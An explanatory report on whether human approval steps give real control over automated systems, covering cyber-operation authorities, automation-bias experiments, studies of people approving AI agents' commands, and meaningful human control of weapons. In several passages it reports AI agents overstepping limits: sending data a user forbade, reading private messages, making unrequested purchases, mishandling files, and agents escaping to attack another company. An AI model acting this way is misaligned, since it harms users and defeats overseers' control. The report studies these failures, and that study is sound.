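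### Who may approve an attack

American companies may not hack back on their own authority. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers and makes no exception for victims, so a company that let its software break into an attacker's machine would risk prosecution. The Act exempts lawfully authorised work by law-enforcement and intelligence agencies.

Government officials have mainly argued about how senior the approver must be. The White House's *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, a secret 2012 directive known as PPD-20, required the president's approval for operations likely to have significant consequences, such as deaths or retaliation against the United States. If there was no time to ask the president, it let the defence secretary act against an imminent or ongoing attack under procedures agreed beforehand.

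President Trump rescinded PPD-20 in August 2018. Critics had complained that consulting so many agencies caused needless delay, and John Bolton, then national security adviser, wrote that he had found cyber operations "frozen solid". The replacement, NSPM-13, delegates authority to the defence secretary for "time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace", according to Lawfare's *President Biden’s Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations*. The Pentagon can then make decisions that would otherwise fall to the National Security Council, which coordinates policy for the president. Borghard and Lonergan, both then at the Army Cyber Institute, explain that the change was meant to give the head of US Cyber Command powers comparable to those of other senior commanders.

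A White House official says in CyberScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded ‘operational success,’ Federal CISO says* that the new process is much quicker, though he was praising his own administration's policy. The older process gave the State Department, for example, a chance to object before an operation crossed an ally's network. According to CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon*, the Biden administration partly reversed the change, keeping the delegation but letting other agencies challenge operations that worried them. Nothing public suggests that either directive lets software choose its own targets, but the text of NSPM-13 is still secret.

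### Private companies under government orders

In March 2026 an official in the National Cyber Director's office said the administration had no plans to authorise private attacks, telling a conference, "We're not interested in fighting pirates with pirates" (Tom's Hardware, *White House authorizes private companies to launch 'hack-back' cyberattacks*). Five months later, President Trump signed a memorandum that lets vetted companies spy on foreign cybercriminals and destroy their systems.

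Under the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), the companies still can't start an operation until one official from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security have reviewed it and approved it in writing. The officials may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force under international law. Tom's Hardware reports that a classified annex specifies who could approve such an operation, but the published text mentions the annex only in connection with workflow and the choice of targets.

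The memorandum requires a human to approve each operation, but not each action within it. It sets no limit on how many computers one approval may cover, and it neither mentions nor prohibits AI agents. An official could sign a plan in the morning and an agent could carry out thousands of steps under it by evening, though the implementing procedures might rule this out.

Officials must also assume that a group is independent of any government unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. That makes approval easier when the evidence is ambiguous, which is when mistakes about identity are most likely. A company must stop and notify the government if it finds that an operation has exceeded its approved limits. All three examples in the text involve Americans or computers in the United States. A hospital in another country would get the same protection only if the approved plan excluded it.

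American approval doesn't make a break-in legal in the country where it happens. Former officials worry about escalation and liability (Volz, *Trump gives green light to US companies to aim hacks at cybercriminals*). Bailey doubts that executives of the most capable companies will accept such ill-defined risks (*The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, 2026). In mid-October the government was still looking for people to lead the programme and had not decided how to pay or protect companies (DiMolfetta, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*, 2026).

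### What the UN talks settled

No rule agreed in the UN's cyber talks requires a human to approve a cyber operation. A working group open to all member states adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025. The report confirms that international law, including the UN Charter, applies in cyberspace, but leaves states to keep discussing how. The group's norms of responsible behaviour are voluntary and non-binding, according to IISD, a research institute based in Canada.

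According to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*, the talks went no further because Western governments wanted to put the existing norms into practice before writing more, while Russia pressed for legally binding measures. The UN group's report recognises security risks from AI but contains no concrete measures against them. Negotiators also dropped proposals for oversight of commercial hacking tools.

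The talks continue in a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which was due to begin work by March 2026. CADE's *OEWG 2021-2025 adopts its Final Report* sets out its structure: an annual plenary session, a review conference every five years, and two specialist groups, one of them on helping countries build their defences. States can discuss a rule on human approval there if they want one, but they have no existing text to start from.

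Existing law already gives states a reason to be careful. A state that has suffered an unlawful act by another may respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful. The UN's International Law Commission says that a state does this at its own risk, so a government whose software hit the wrong country could not use a forged address as an excuse. A voluntary norm from 2015 comes closest to requiring human judgement. Under it, states should consider the wider context of an incident and the difficulty of establishing who caused it, which no official can do if the counterattack starts within a second.

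## Does a human approval step give real control?

A rule can require a person to approve a machine's action, but it doesn't ensure that the person will decide well. In one test with more than a thousand people, 86 percent approved a dangerous command.

Approval steps have three main weaknesses. People pay less attention to a machine that is usually right, they often defer to its advice, and requests can arrive faster than anyone can judge them. Better information and automated checks seem to help, but there is little evidence for some popular remedies, such as adding a second reviewer.

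### Missing faults and following bad advice

Much of the early research on automation bias used simulated cockpits. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people who monitored a simulated flight with and without a computer that tracked the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, and the half who worked without the computer did better than the half who had its help.

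People who use an automated aid can make errors of omission, missing a problem because the aid didn't alert them. These are mostly lapses of attention. They can also make errors of commission, following the aid's wrong advice, and this can happen even when they are paying attention if they trust the machine over other evidence.

As with driverless cars, an approval step can't help when the machine overlooks a problem and sends no request.

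Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and concluded that attention plays a central part in both kinds of error. People monitor a machine worst when they have other tasks to do, and this affects experts as well as beginners.

People can't always tell afterwards whether they checked. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots describing their decisions in simulated flights tended to "remember" expected signals that had not been there. An approver's honest statement that they checked is therefore weak evidence that they did.

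### Do soldiers defer to the machine?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. Most then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

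People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after getting advice from the AI. That chance peaked at 25 percent among people with slightly more knowledge and experience, and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. A little knowledge seems to make people more willing to rely on AI.

These figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure reliance rather than error. Reliance was also quite sensible for many participants, because on average they had identified only 2.65 of the 5 practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing.

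*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compares them with 702 of the earlier participants who had attended university and were 25 or younger. When the AI gave wrong advice about one of the easier images, cadets had an estimated 8 percent chance of following it, compared with 18 percent for the public.

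Both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, and that mistake can also do harm. Across all the trials in that comparison, including those where the AI was right, the public followed wrong advice in 9 percent and rejected correct advice in 45 percent. For cadets the figures were 4 and 44 percent.

Military training may explain why the cadets followed bad advice less often than the public, but the study can't establish that. The cadets took the survey three years after the public did, and they were better at the task, getting 77 percent of practice images right compared with the public's 52 percent. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference in how often the two groups followed bad advice.

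The experiment probably understates how much people defer to machines in real approval steps, because every participant had to make their own judgement before seeing the machine's. Reviewers who see the machine's answer first, as Lavender's users did, have no earlier judgement to defend.

### Twelve seconds for each request

Suppose one reviewer receives 300 requests an hour. An hour has 3,600 seconds, which leaves 12 seconds for each.

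*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how long people take to review a request when the danger lies in what happened earlier. In one scenario, a user tells an AI agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send it. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

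Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Twenty people used each of four approval screens.

| Approval screen | Median time | Requests an hour at that pace | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 16.3 s | 221 | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| Exact details of the action | 23.4 s | 154 | 43.3% | 90.0% |
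| Details, user's instructions and full log | 38.6 s | 93 | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 33.2 s | 108 | 24.2% | 85.8% |

With the best screen, people took about 33 seconds to review each request. If 300 requests arrived every hour, a reviewer working at that pace would fall another 192 behind each hour, so keeping up would take three reviewers. A single reviewer could keep up only by spending 12 seconds on each request. That is less time than people took even with the most basic screen, and with that screen they approved more than half of the harmful requests.

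Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and the last screen's advantage over the full log could be due to chance. Half the requests were harmful, which probably made people more suspicious than they would be at work. Many decisions need far longer than 33 seconds. One Israeli officer described an even shorter check, 20 seconds for each Lavender target, though Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such brief checks were probably wrong.

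### Approving an AI agent's commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 86 percent of people approved a dangerous command. Claude Code is an AI agent for programmers that used to ask before running most commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company, which replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

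Anthropic published this result to justify replacing human approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in people doing badly. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study and had nothing of their own to lose, so real users may be more careful. Real users approve 97 percent of requests, but that figure alone doesn't show whether they are careful, because most requests are probably safe.

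Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that people outside the software industry did better. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked about 60 percent of these seven, spending roughly eight seconds on each request. Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes, since the one of the seven they approved most often was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome.

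Finished work can be harder to judge than a single action. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers code from an AI agent that passed the automatic checks but sometimes contained a hidden defect. The programmers fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they succeeded and 5.8 when they failed, though some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the defect.

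Too many requests can also lead people to remove the approval step. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. The practitioners checked less carefully when they trusted the agent or were short of time. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so software that treats them as a user's preferences could make a tired person's habits permanent.

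### False security and misplaced blame

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Officials adopt flawed algorithms because a person is supposed to catch the errors, but most of the evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably. The rules therefore create a false sense of security and let officials and the companies that sell the algorithms avoid responsibility for the harm. Green would require agencies to show that evidence supports both the algorithm and the proposed oversight before they adopt a system.

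The person who was supposed to catch the error may then take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title term for a human who is held responsible for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator.

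The idea fits the Patriot officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. It fits the Tempe operator less well, because she could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road.

Green is right that an approval step doesn't make a bad system acceptable, but the step can still be useful. A reviewer who blocks 60 percent of unwanted actions prevents a good deal of harm. An organisation that relies on the reviewer should know what percentage the reviewer blocks, and plan for the actions that get through.

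### Which remedies work?

Training helps in part. In another cockpit experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick taught participants about automation bias. The participants then made fewer errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice from the machine, but no fewer errors of omission, in which they miss a problem it didn't flag. This is probably because learning to doubt the machine's advice doesn't help people notice a problem when it gives none.

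In the same experiment, two-person crews did no better than individuals. If two reviewers each caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands independently, together they would catch about 25 percent. But people who look at the same display tend to make the same mistakes, and each may rely on the other to check. A second reviewer is more likely to help if they have different information from the first.

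There is also little evidence that people perform better when told they will have to answer for their decisions. Mosier and colleagues tried this with pilots and found no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people. Blaming the nearest operator after an accident is therefore unlikely to make the next operator much more vigilant.

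Telling people how reliable a system is can change their behaviour. Cadets at West Point changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested. But the advice was equally likely to be wrong regardless of what they were told, so the experiment could not show whether honest information about uncertainty leads to better decisions.

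The evidence for clearer requests is more encouraging. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, adding the exact details, the user's instructions and the history to approval requests cut approvals of harmful requests from 55 to 32.5 percent. The extra information also more than doubled the time people took and made the work more demanding, so an organisation that adds it may also need more reviewers.

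Reducing the number of requests has not been enough by itself. In Yan's experiment, an automated check approved eight safe actions for one group, leaving them to judge the other ten. This group blocked 54 percent of the unwanted actions, slightly less than people who judged all 18. Another group could set standing rules for categories such as spending money. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. But eighteen requests are unlikely to overload anyone, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a reviewer's load fell from 300 to 30. Anthropic's testers did better early in a session, but they still missed most of the dangerous commands.

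Automated checking has the most impressive figures. In Anthropic's test, its software blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, including 800 that people had approved. People blocked only six that the software had allowed, so using both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. The company has not said how many safe commands the software would also have blocked in that test. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

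Many designers would keep human approval for rare and serious acts. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) proposes rules that block dangerous actions, allow low-risk ones and leave the rest to a person. It sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether they are reversible. The design is sensible, but the paper doesn't test it.

People can also approve a whole plan instead of each step. Anthropic's users reject 39 percent of plans and only 3 percent of individual requests, which suggests they read the plans. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that plans also give people more information than the single line of code in most requests. But users may reject a plan because they would do the job differently, not because it is dangerous. And approving a plan would not have protected the invoices if the agent had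 later departed from it.

Rare approval requests bring back the problem of attention. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers who had just seen the agent fail visibly fixed the next hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases. If the agent completed one task correctly in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. The samples are small, but they suggest that the effect of seeing a machine fail wears off quickly.

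### When approval changes the outcome

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) lists four things that effective oversight depends on: what people can know about the system, what they can change, whether they can stay attentive, and what motivates them. An approval step can fail if any one of these is missing. The remote agent in Austin had time to answer and the power to keep the car waiting, but got the facts wrong.

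The effect of an approval step can be written as a product:

**harm prevented = harmful requests that reach the reviewer × share refused × share of refusals that take effect in time**

If any of the three is close to zero, the step prevents almost nothing, however well the others work.

Refusing harmless requests is also a problem. Suppose 3 of the 300 requests in an hour are harmful, and three reviewers do as well as people did with the best screen in the table. They would refuse about two of the harmful requests, along with 42 of the 297 harmless ones. A business would probably be tempted to tell the reviewers to approve more.

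If software could approve 270 of the harmless requests first, a single reviewer would have two minutes for each of the remaining 30. At the same error rate, the reviewer would wrongly refuse about four. This works only if the software sends the harmful requests to the reviewer, because no one would check the ones it approved by mistake.

How well a system chooses what to send for review can matter more than its overall accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 percent of its work and the other 29.6 percent.

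An organisation can test whether its approval step works by planting requests that look harmful but can't do damage, as Anthropic did, and counting how many its reviewers refuse. It should do this at both the start and end of a shift, with the usual number of requests waiting.

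## What does meaningful human control require?

A person can approve a machine's action without understanding it, so keeping people in charge requires a stricter standard than approval. The best-known such standard is meaningful human control. Campaigners introduced the phrase in the debate on autonomous weapons, and researchers have since applied it to cars, surgical robots and hiring software.

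Supporters of meaningful human control disagree about the details, but most accounts require that a machine respond to the reasons people have for and against what it does, and that somebody understand it well enough to answer for the results. Having a person approve each act is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet that standard.

### A promise that ruled nothing out

In March 2013 a British defence minister promised that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The campaign group Article 36 thought this meant very little. The Ministry of Defence said in its own guidance that it would be "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its sensors alone. The ministry considered this legal if the system could properly assess the rules of war.

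Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) points out that people would always set some of the parameters of an autonomous weapon's mission. If that is enough for human control, no weapon lacks it. The group therefore called for "meaningful" control over individual attacks, and Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, credit it with the first use of the phrase. Article 36 set three minimum requirements:

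- The operator and planners have adequate information about the target area, the reason for suggesting each target, the aim of the mission and the weapon's likely effects.
- A human takes a positive action to start the attack.
- The people who assess the information and carry out the attack are accountable for the outcome.

The second requirement is easy to meet without the first, so Article 36 (2015) later added that control must involve more than pressing a button when a computer prompts it.

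Article 36 doesn't demand a separate approval for every explosion, because one attack can include several targets. But it says control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that each need their own timely consideration. The ten drones launched near Bakhmut would probably fail this test, because any soldier they found might have been wounded or trying to surrender.

### Tests for weapons

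Horowitz and Scharre, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, started from the weapons armies already had. They objected to stricter proposals from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which wanted commanders to have full awareness of the target area and a way to abort the attack. A stone can't be recalled once it leaves a sling, and commanders have lacked a live picture of their targets since at least the invention of the catapult. Because almost no weapon has ever met the stricter standard, it does little to identify what is new about autonomous ones.

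One proposed test of meaningful human control over a weapon has three parts. People must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their use of it is lawful. Designers must also have tested the weapon and trained its users to control it.

A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft too far away to see can have meaningful control, even though all the information comes from sensors. So can the crews of automatic defences like Phalanx, who decide when to switch the weapon on, set the rules for its use and watch it work, but don't approve each shot. At least 30 countries had such defences in 2015.

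*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, focuses on unpredictability. An autonomous weapon is triggered by its surroundings, so its user doesn't know exactly what it will hit. The report calls for the user to be reasonably certain about the weapon's effects in the place where it is used, and to exercise judgement in the specific attack. Armies can combine three kinds of measure to achieve this.

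| Measure | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the weapon | Narrow target types, a small area, a short time, automatic shutdown | Technical criteria can miss a change in a target's legal protection |
| Limits on its surroundings | Barriers, warnings, exclusion zones | Hard to keep civilians out of populated areas |
| Human supervision | A live view, a trained user, a way to stop the weapon | People lose concentration and trust the machine too much |

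Boulanin and colleagues doubt that one combination of measures would suit every weapon. They think weapons used against people will probably always need some human supervision or direct remote control, because a fighter can surrender at any moment. The first two measures might be enough for weapons used against objects, but only in a few narrow cases. A weapon that searches for radars for an hour over an empty stretch of sea might be one such case, but the same weapon circling an inhabited region for nine hours probably would not.

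They also warn about weapons that select a target and then wait for a person's approval. If that person approves the machine's calculation without scrutinising it, they consider the system an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one.

### Tracking and tracing

These tests list things to check, but they don't explain why passing them amounts to control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, look for an explanation in the philosophy of free will. They start from a theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if it came from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. On this theory, a man who sees a reason to go outside and help a stranger, but can't act on it because of his agoraphobia, isn't responsible for staying indoors.

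Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people decide and act. They arrive at two conditions, both of which a system must meet:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts those reasons depend on.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or uses the system is in a position to understand what it can do, and also to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

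Tracking comes from Robert Nozick's definition of knowledge, and it concerns what would happen if the facts were different. Suppose a commander does not want to strike if children are near the target. A weapon tracks that reason only if both of these are true:

**If children were present, the weapon would recognise this and hold back.**

**If no children were present, it would not hold back on their account.**

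A good record doesn't establish tracking, because a system can get the right answers by relying on the wrong feature. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Their account doesn't require perfect reliability, so someone has to decide how much is enough for a given purpose.

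The usual example of tracing is a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car when it crashes but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. With machines, tracing can also lead to someone else, such as a designer who made it impossible for the user to check what the system would do.

Neither condition explicitly requires human approval. Peter Asaro, by contrast, thinks a human must decide to start each attack close to the time it happens. Mark Roorda argues that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before they deploy a weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can be in control from a distance, but they doubt that following a procedure is enough. They quote Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, who lists things a general would have to consider, including whether the weapon can comply with the law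 in that particular battle, whether staff could switch it off in time and whether the enemy could tamper with it. A general could follow the procedure and still misjudge all of these.

### A car, a missile battery and a worm

Three cases from earlier sections come out differently when the two conditions are applied to them.

| Case | Did a person approve the act? | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
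| Cruise robotaxi, 2023 | No | Failed | Probably met |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Yes | Failed | Doubtful |
| Stuxnet | No | Largely met for damage, poorly for spread | Probably met |

The Cruise robotaxi pulled over to make the scene safer, but it should have stayed still because a woman was underneath it. It would also have pulled over after an ordinary side impact with nobody beneath it, so its behaviour didn't depend on the fact that mattered most. Tracing is less of a problem, because Cruise's engineers designed the response and could have worked out what it would do after a misclassified collision. That didn't protect the woman, but it made it easier to hold the company responsible.

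The Patriot crew in Kuwait did authorise their shot, but the system had misclassified the Tornado as a missile because of its flight path, much as the wolf software relied on snow to identify wolves. A well-informed crew could have corrected the error, but this one had little to check the classification against and approved the shot without catching it.

Tracing is doubtful because one person has to meet both halves of the condition. The people who set Patriot's criteria may have known how broad they were but expected crews to make the final decision. The crew knew the decision was theirs, but the Army had trained them to trust the system. This is partly a guess about what the people who set the criteria believed. If it is right, it matches a case Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe, in which programmers understand a weapon's limits but don't feel responsible for its use, while commanders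 feel responsible but overestimate the weapon.

Nobody could approve Stuxnet's actions once it was inside the Iranian plant. The limits on its spread worked poorly, but its developers had specified their target so precisely that the worm would not have interfered with other equipment. Developers who could be that precise presumably also understood what the worm would do.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends, so calling Stuxnet controlled does not mean approving of it. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, her control over it is part of what makes her guilty.

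Stuxnet also shows that the weakest part of the theory is the word "relevant". The worm tracked its developers' reasons fairly well, but the plant's staff and the owners of the other infected computers had reasons too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who agree on the tracking condition can still disagree about whose reasons count. Their test therefore can't always settle a dispute, although it does show what the dispute is about.

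### Four properties for engineers

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes four properties meant to turn tracking and tracing into something engineers can build.

The first requirement is that designers state where the system ought to operate, as well as where it can. Makers of automated vehicles already specify the roads and weather their vehicles can handle. They would also have to decide, for example, how fast a car should pass a school at drop-off time.

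Second, the people and the machine need compatible models of the situation and of each other's roles. According to Hawley, this was missing when an officer ordered Patriot launchers to "ready" without realising that this authorised a launch.

The third property is an ordering:

**ability to control ≥ authority to control ≥ responsibility**

A driver who can take the wheel at any time has full authority over the car. But if the car's design has led the driver to stop following the road, or the car sounds an alert only a fifth of a second before impact, the driver has far too little ability to exercise that authority. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues make the same point about a manager who has the final say on whom to hire but just signs off on the software's recommendations. Holding such people fully responsible makes them scapegoats, a problem Elish calls the "moral crumple zone".

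The fourth property links the machine's actions to human decisions in both directions. People who make a morally important decision should know at the time that they will have to answer for it, and investigators should later be able to find the decisions that led to any outcome. This requires records. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that the property may be more demanding than the original idea of tracing. Stuxnet's developers may have understood the worm perfectly, but it would still lack this property because no government has admitted to making it.

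The four properties are more useful to a design team than an instruction to respect human reasons. But Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues illustrate them with two invented scenarios, one about driving and one about hiring. They don't measure whether systems with these properties do less harm.

### Can nobody be responsible?

Much of the interest in control comes from a worry about what happens without it. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines a responsibility gap as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004 for machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

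1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can sufficiently predict and control it.
2. Nobody can sufficiently predict or control a machine that changes its own rules as it learns, or that truly chooses its own targets.
3. So its designers and users are not responsible for what it chooses.
4. The machine can't be responsible either, because punishing it would make no sense.
5. So nobody is responsible.
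6. It is wrong to fight a war with a weapon if nobody can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
7. So armies should not use such weapons.

The last two steps are Sparrow's. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up learning machines, so he believed society would have to face the gap.

The third step is the weakest. People can foresee the kind of harm an act might do even when they can't predict the act itself. A drunk driver can foresee hitting someone without knowing who it will be. Commanders who release a weapon among civilians without knowing how it picks targets have knowingly risked those civilians' lives, and can be held responsible for doing so. So can a developer who skipped the tests or an operator who ignored a warning.

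OpenAI's agents closely resemble the machines Matthias had in mind, since nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. But after the warnings it had in May and June, OpenAI could have foreseen the risk of another escape, though not who the victim would be.

Sparrow anticipates part of this reply. If a weapon really chooses its own targets, he argues, the commander's orders don't determine whom it kills, and it would be unfair to blame the commander for those deaths. His argument has some force, because being responsible for a reckless launch is less serious than being responsible for a killing. It is much weaker for weapons like Harpy, which follow fixed criteria that their users can learn.

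Even so, some gaps remain. Nobody can be held responsible for a danger that no reasonable person would have foreseen. When programmers and commanders each rely on the other, as may have happened with Patriot, perhaps no single person's failure was serious enough to explain the deaths. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would deal with this beforehand by training commanders until they both understand the weapon and feel responsible for it.

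The law can fill part of the gap in responsibility through strict liability, which lets a court make a company pay for harm without proof that anyone was at fault. Criminal guilt is harder to establish because it usually depends on what a person knew and intended. Victims' families may therefore get compensation even when there is nobody to convict.

### Is "control" the right word?

Critics' first complaint is that the phrase is vague. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* points out that people who use it may mean control over the weapon, over its critical functions or over individual attacks. A crew that can switch off its Phalanx gun has control over the weapon but not over each shot. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, say that even supporters have not agreed on what the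 standard should contain. Horowitz and Scharre fear that it could become a platitude that appears to solve the problem. In a statement during the 2015 diplomatic talks, CNAS declined to say whether the concept was useful.

People also disagree about whether meaningful human control adds anything to existing law. Some supporters see it as a way to help armies comply with the laws of war, while others want a separate rule that could prohibit a weapon even if its use met all the existing ones. Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* objects that the law already requires commanders to gather information about a target and a weapon's effects. This is a fair criticism of the information requirement, but it works less well against tracing, since a strike can be lawful even if nobody involved understood the system that carried it out.

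Merel Ekelhof raises a more basic objection in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019). She compares meaningful human control with how armed forces operate, and concludes that the concept is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role. Horowitz and Scharre give an example that supports her. When a pilot bombs a target chosen in advance, lawyers, staff officers and commanders may have approved it, sensors find it, and a computer guides the bomb. The pilot, like everyone else involved, controls only part of the attack.

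Horowitz and Scharre answer that each person is accountable for their own part. That works if no responsibility is left unassigned. Ekelhof is right that asking only about the last operator misses most of the decisions, but spreading decisions over many people also makes it easier for each to assume that someone else understands the weapon. Her objection is therefore a reason to examine the whole chain of decisions, which the tracing condition already allows.

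The US Department of Defense prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person who presses a button whenever a light comes on exercises no judgment, but commanders can exercise it before they launch a weapon that nobody can recall. "Control" seems to imply that someone can still steer the weapon after launch. According to an article from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, however, the earliest version of the concept never required physical control, and human control includes all the structures people create to manage war. If so, the two standards are close. Ekelhof compared such formulas in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018) and found that most of the disagreement was at the margins.

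The choice between "judgment" and "control" matters most for weapons that keep acting long after someone decides to use them. If a commander launches a Harpy, a drone that attacks radars, and a radar moves next to a hospital hours later, the commander's judgment may have been sound at launch, but the weapon can't take the hospital into account.

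## What have states agreed about human control of weapons?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The strongest agreement so far is a non-binding text that the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted in September 2026. It affirms that people must exercise judgement if these weapons are to be used lawfully, but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. In November the same states agreed to spend two more years working out an instrument, but they didn't decide whether it would be legally binding.

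### What existing law requires

All sides in the talks accept that international humanitarian law (IHL) applies to autonomous weapons. Under IHL, attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects. They must not attack if they expect civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate, and they must take feasible precautions to protect civilians.

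These judgements can go out of date after launch, and states and campaigners disagree about when a person has to make them. Human Rights Watch argues that people should exercise control at the time of the attack, according to Varella's (2025) *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*. Australia, Brazil, France and Germany replied that direct control isn't always necessary.

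In a debate recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the delegate of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said that people must control the weapon's effects in each specific attack. Even the ICRC, which wants a new treaty, doesn't claim that the law always requires direct control of the weapon itself.

### The case against a new treaty

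The United States argues that human control is one way of complying with the law and not a legal requirement in itself. It also says that states understand the term differently, so a standard based on it would vary from country to country. It would rather spell out existing duties and list measures that help armies meet them. Australia and the United Kingdom supported the disputed term, but Varella reports that they accepted the American point that existing law does not require human control in itself. Their agreement makes this a strong point, though it doesn't settle whether states should create a new requirement.

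Russia sees "big advantages" in autonomous weapons, which it says can reduce the harm that international humanitarian law is meant to limit. At a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate called human control important but wanted each state to choose its own methods. He said he had heard no convincing argument for banning such weapons in advance.

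Israel objects mainly to the phrase "human judgement and control", because pairing the two terms could suggest that someone has to supervise the weapon continuously. Israel says people can also exercise judgement when they design a weapon, plan its mission and decide to activate it. In the same debate, Singapore gave the example of air defence, where a person may have only seconds to intervene.

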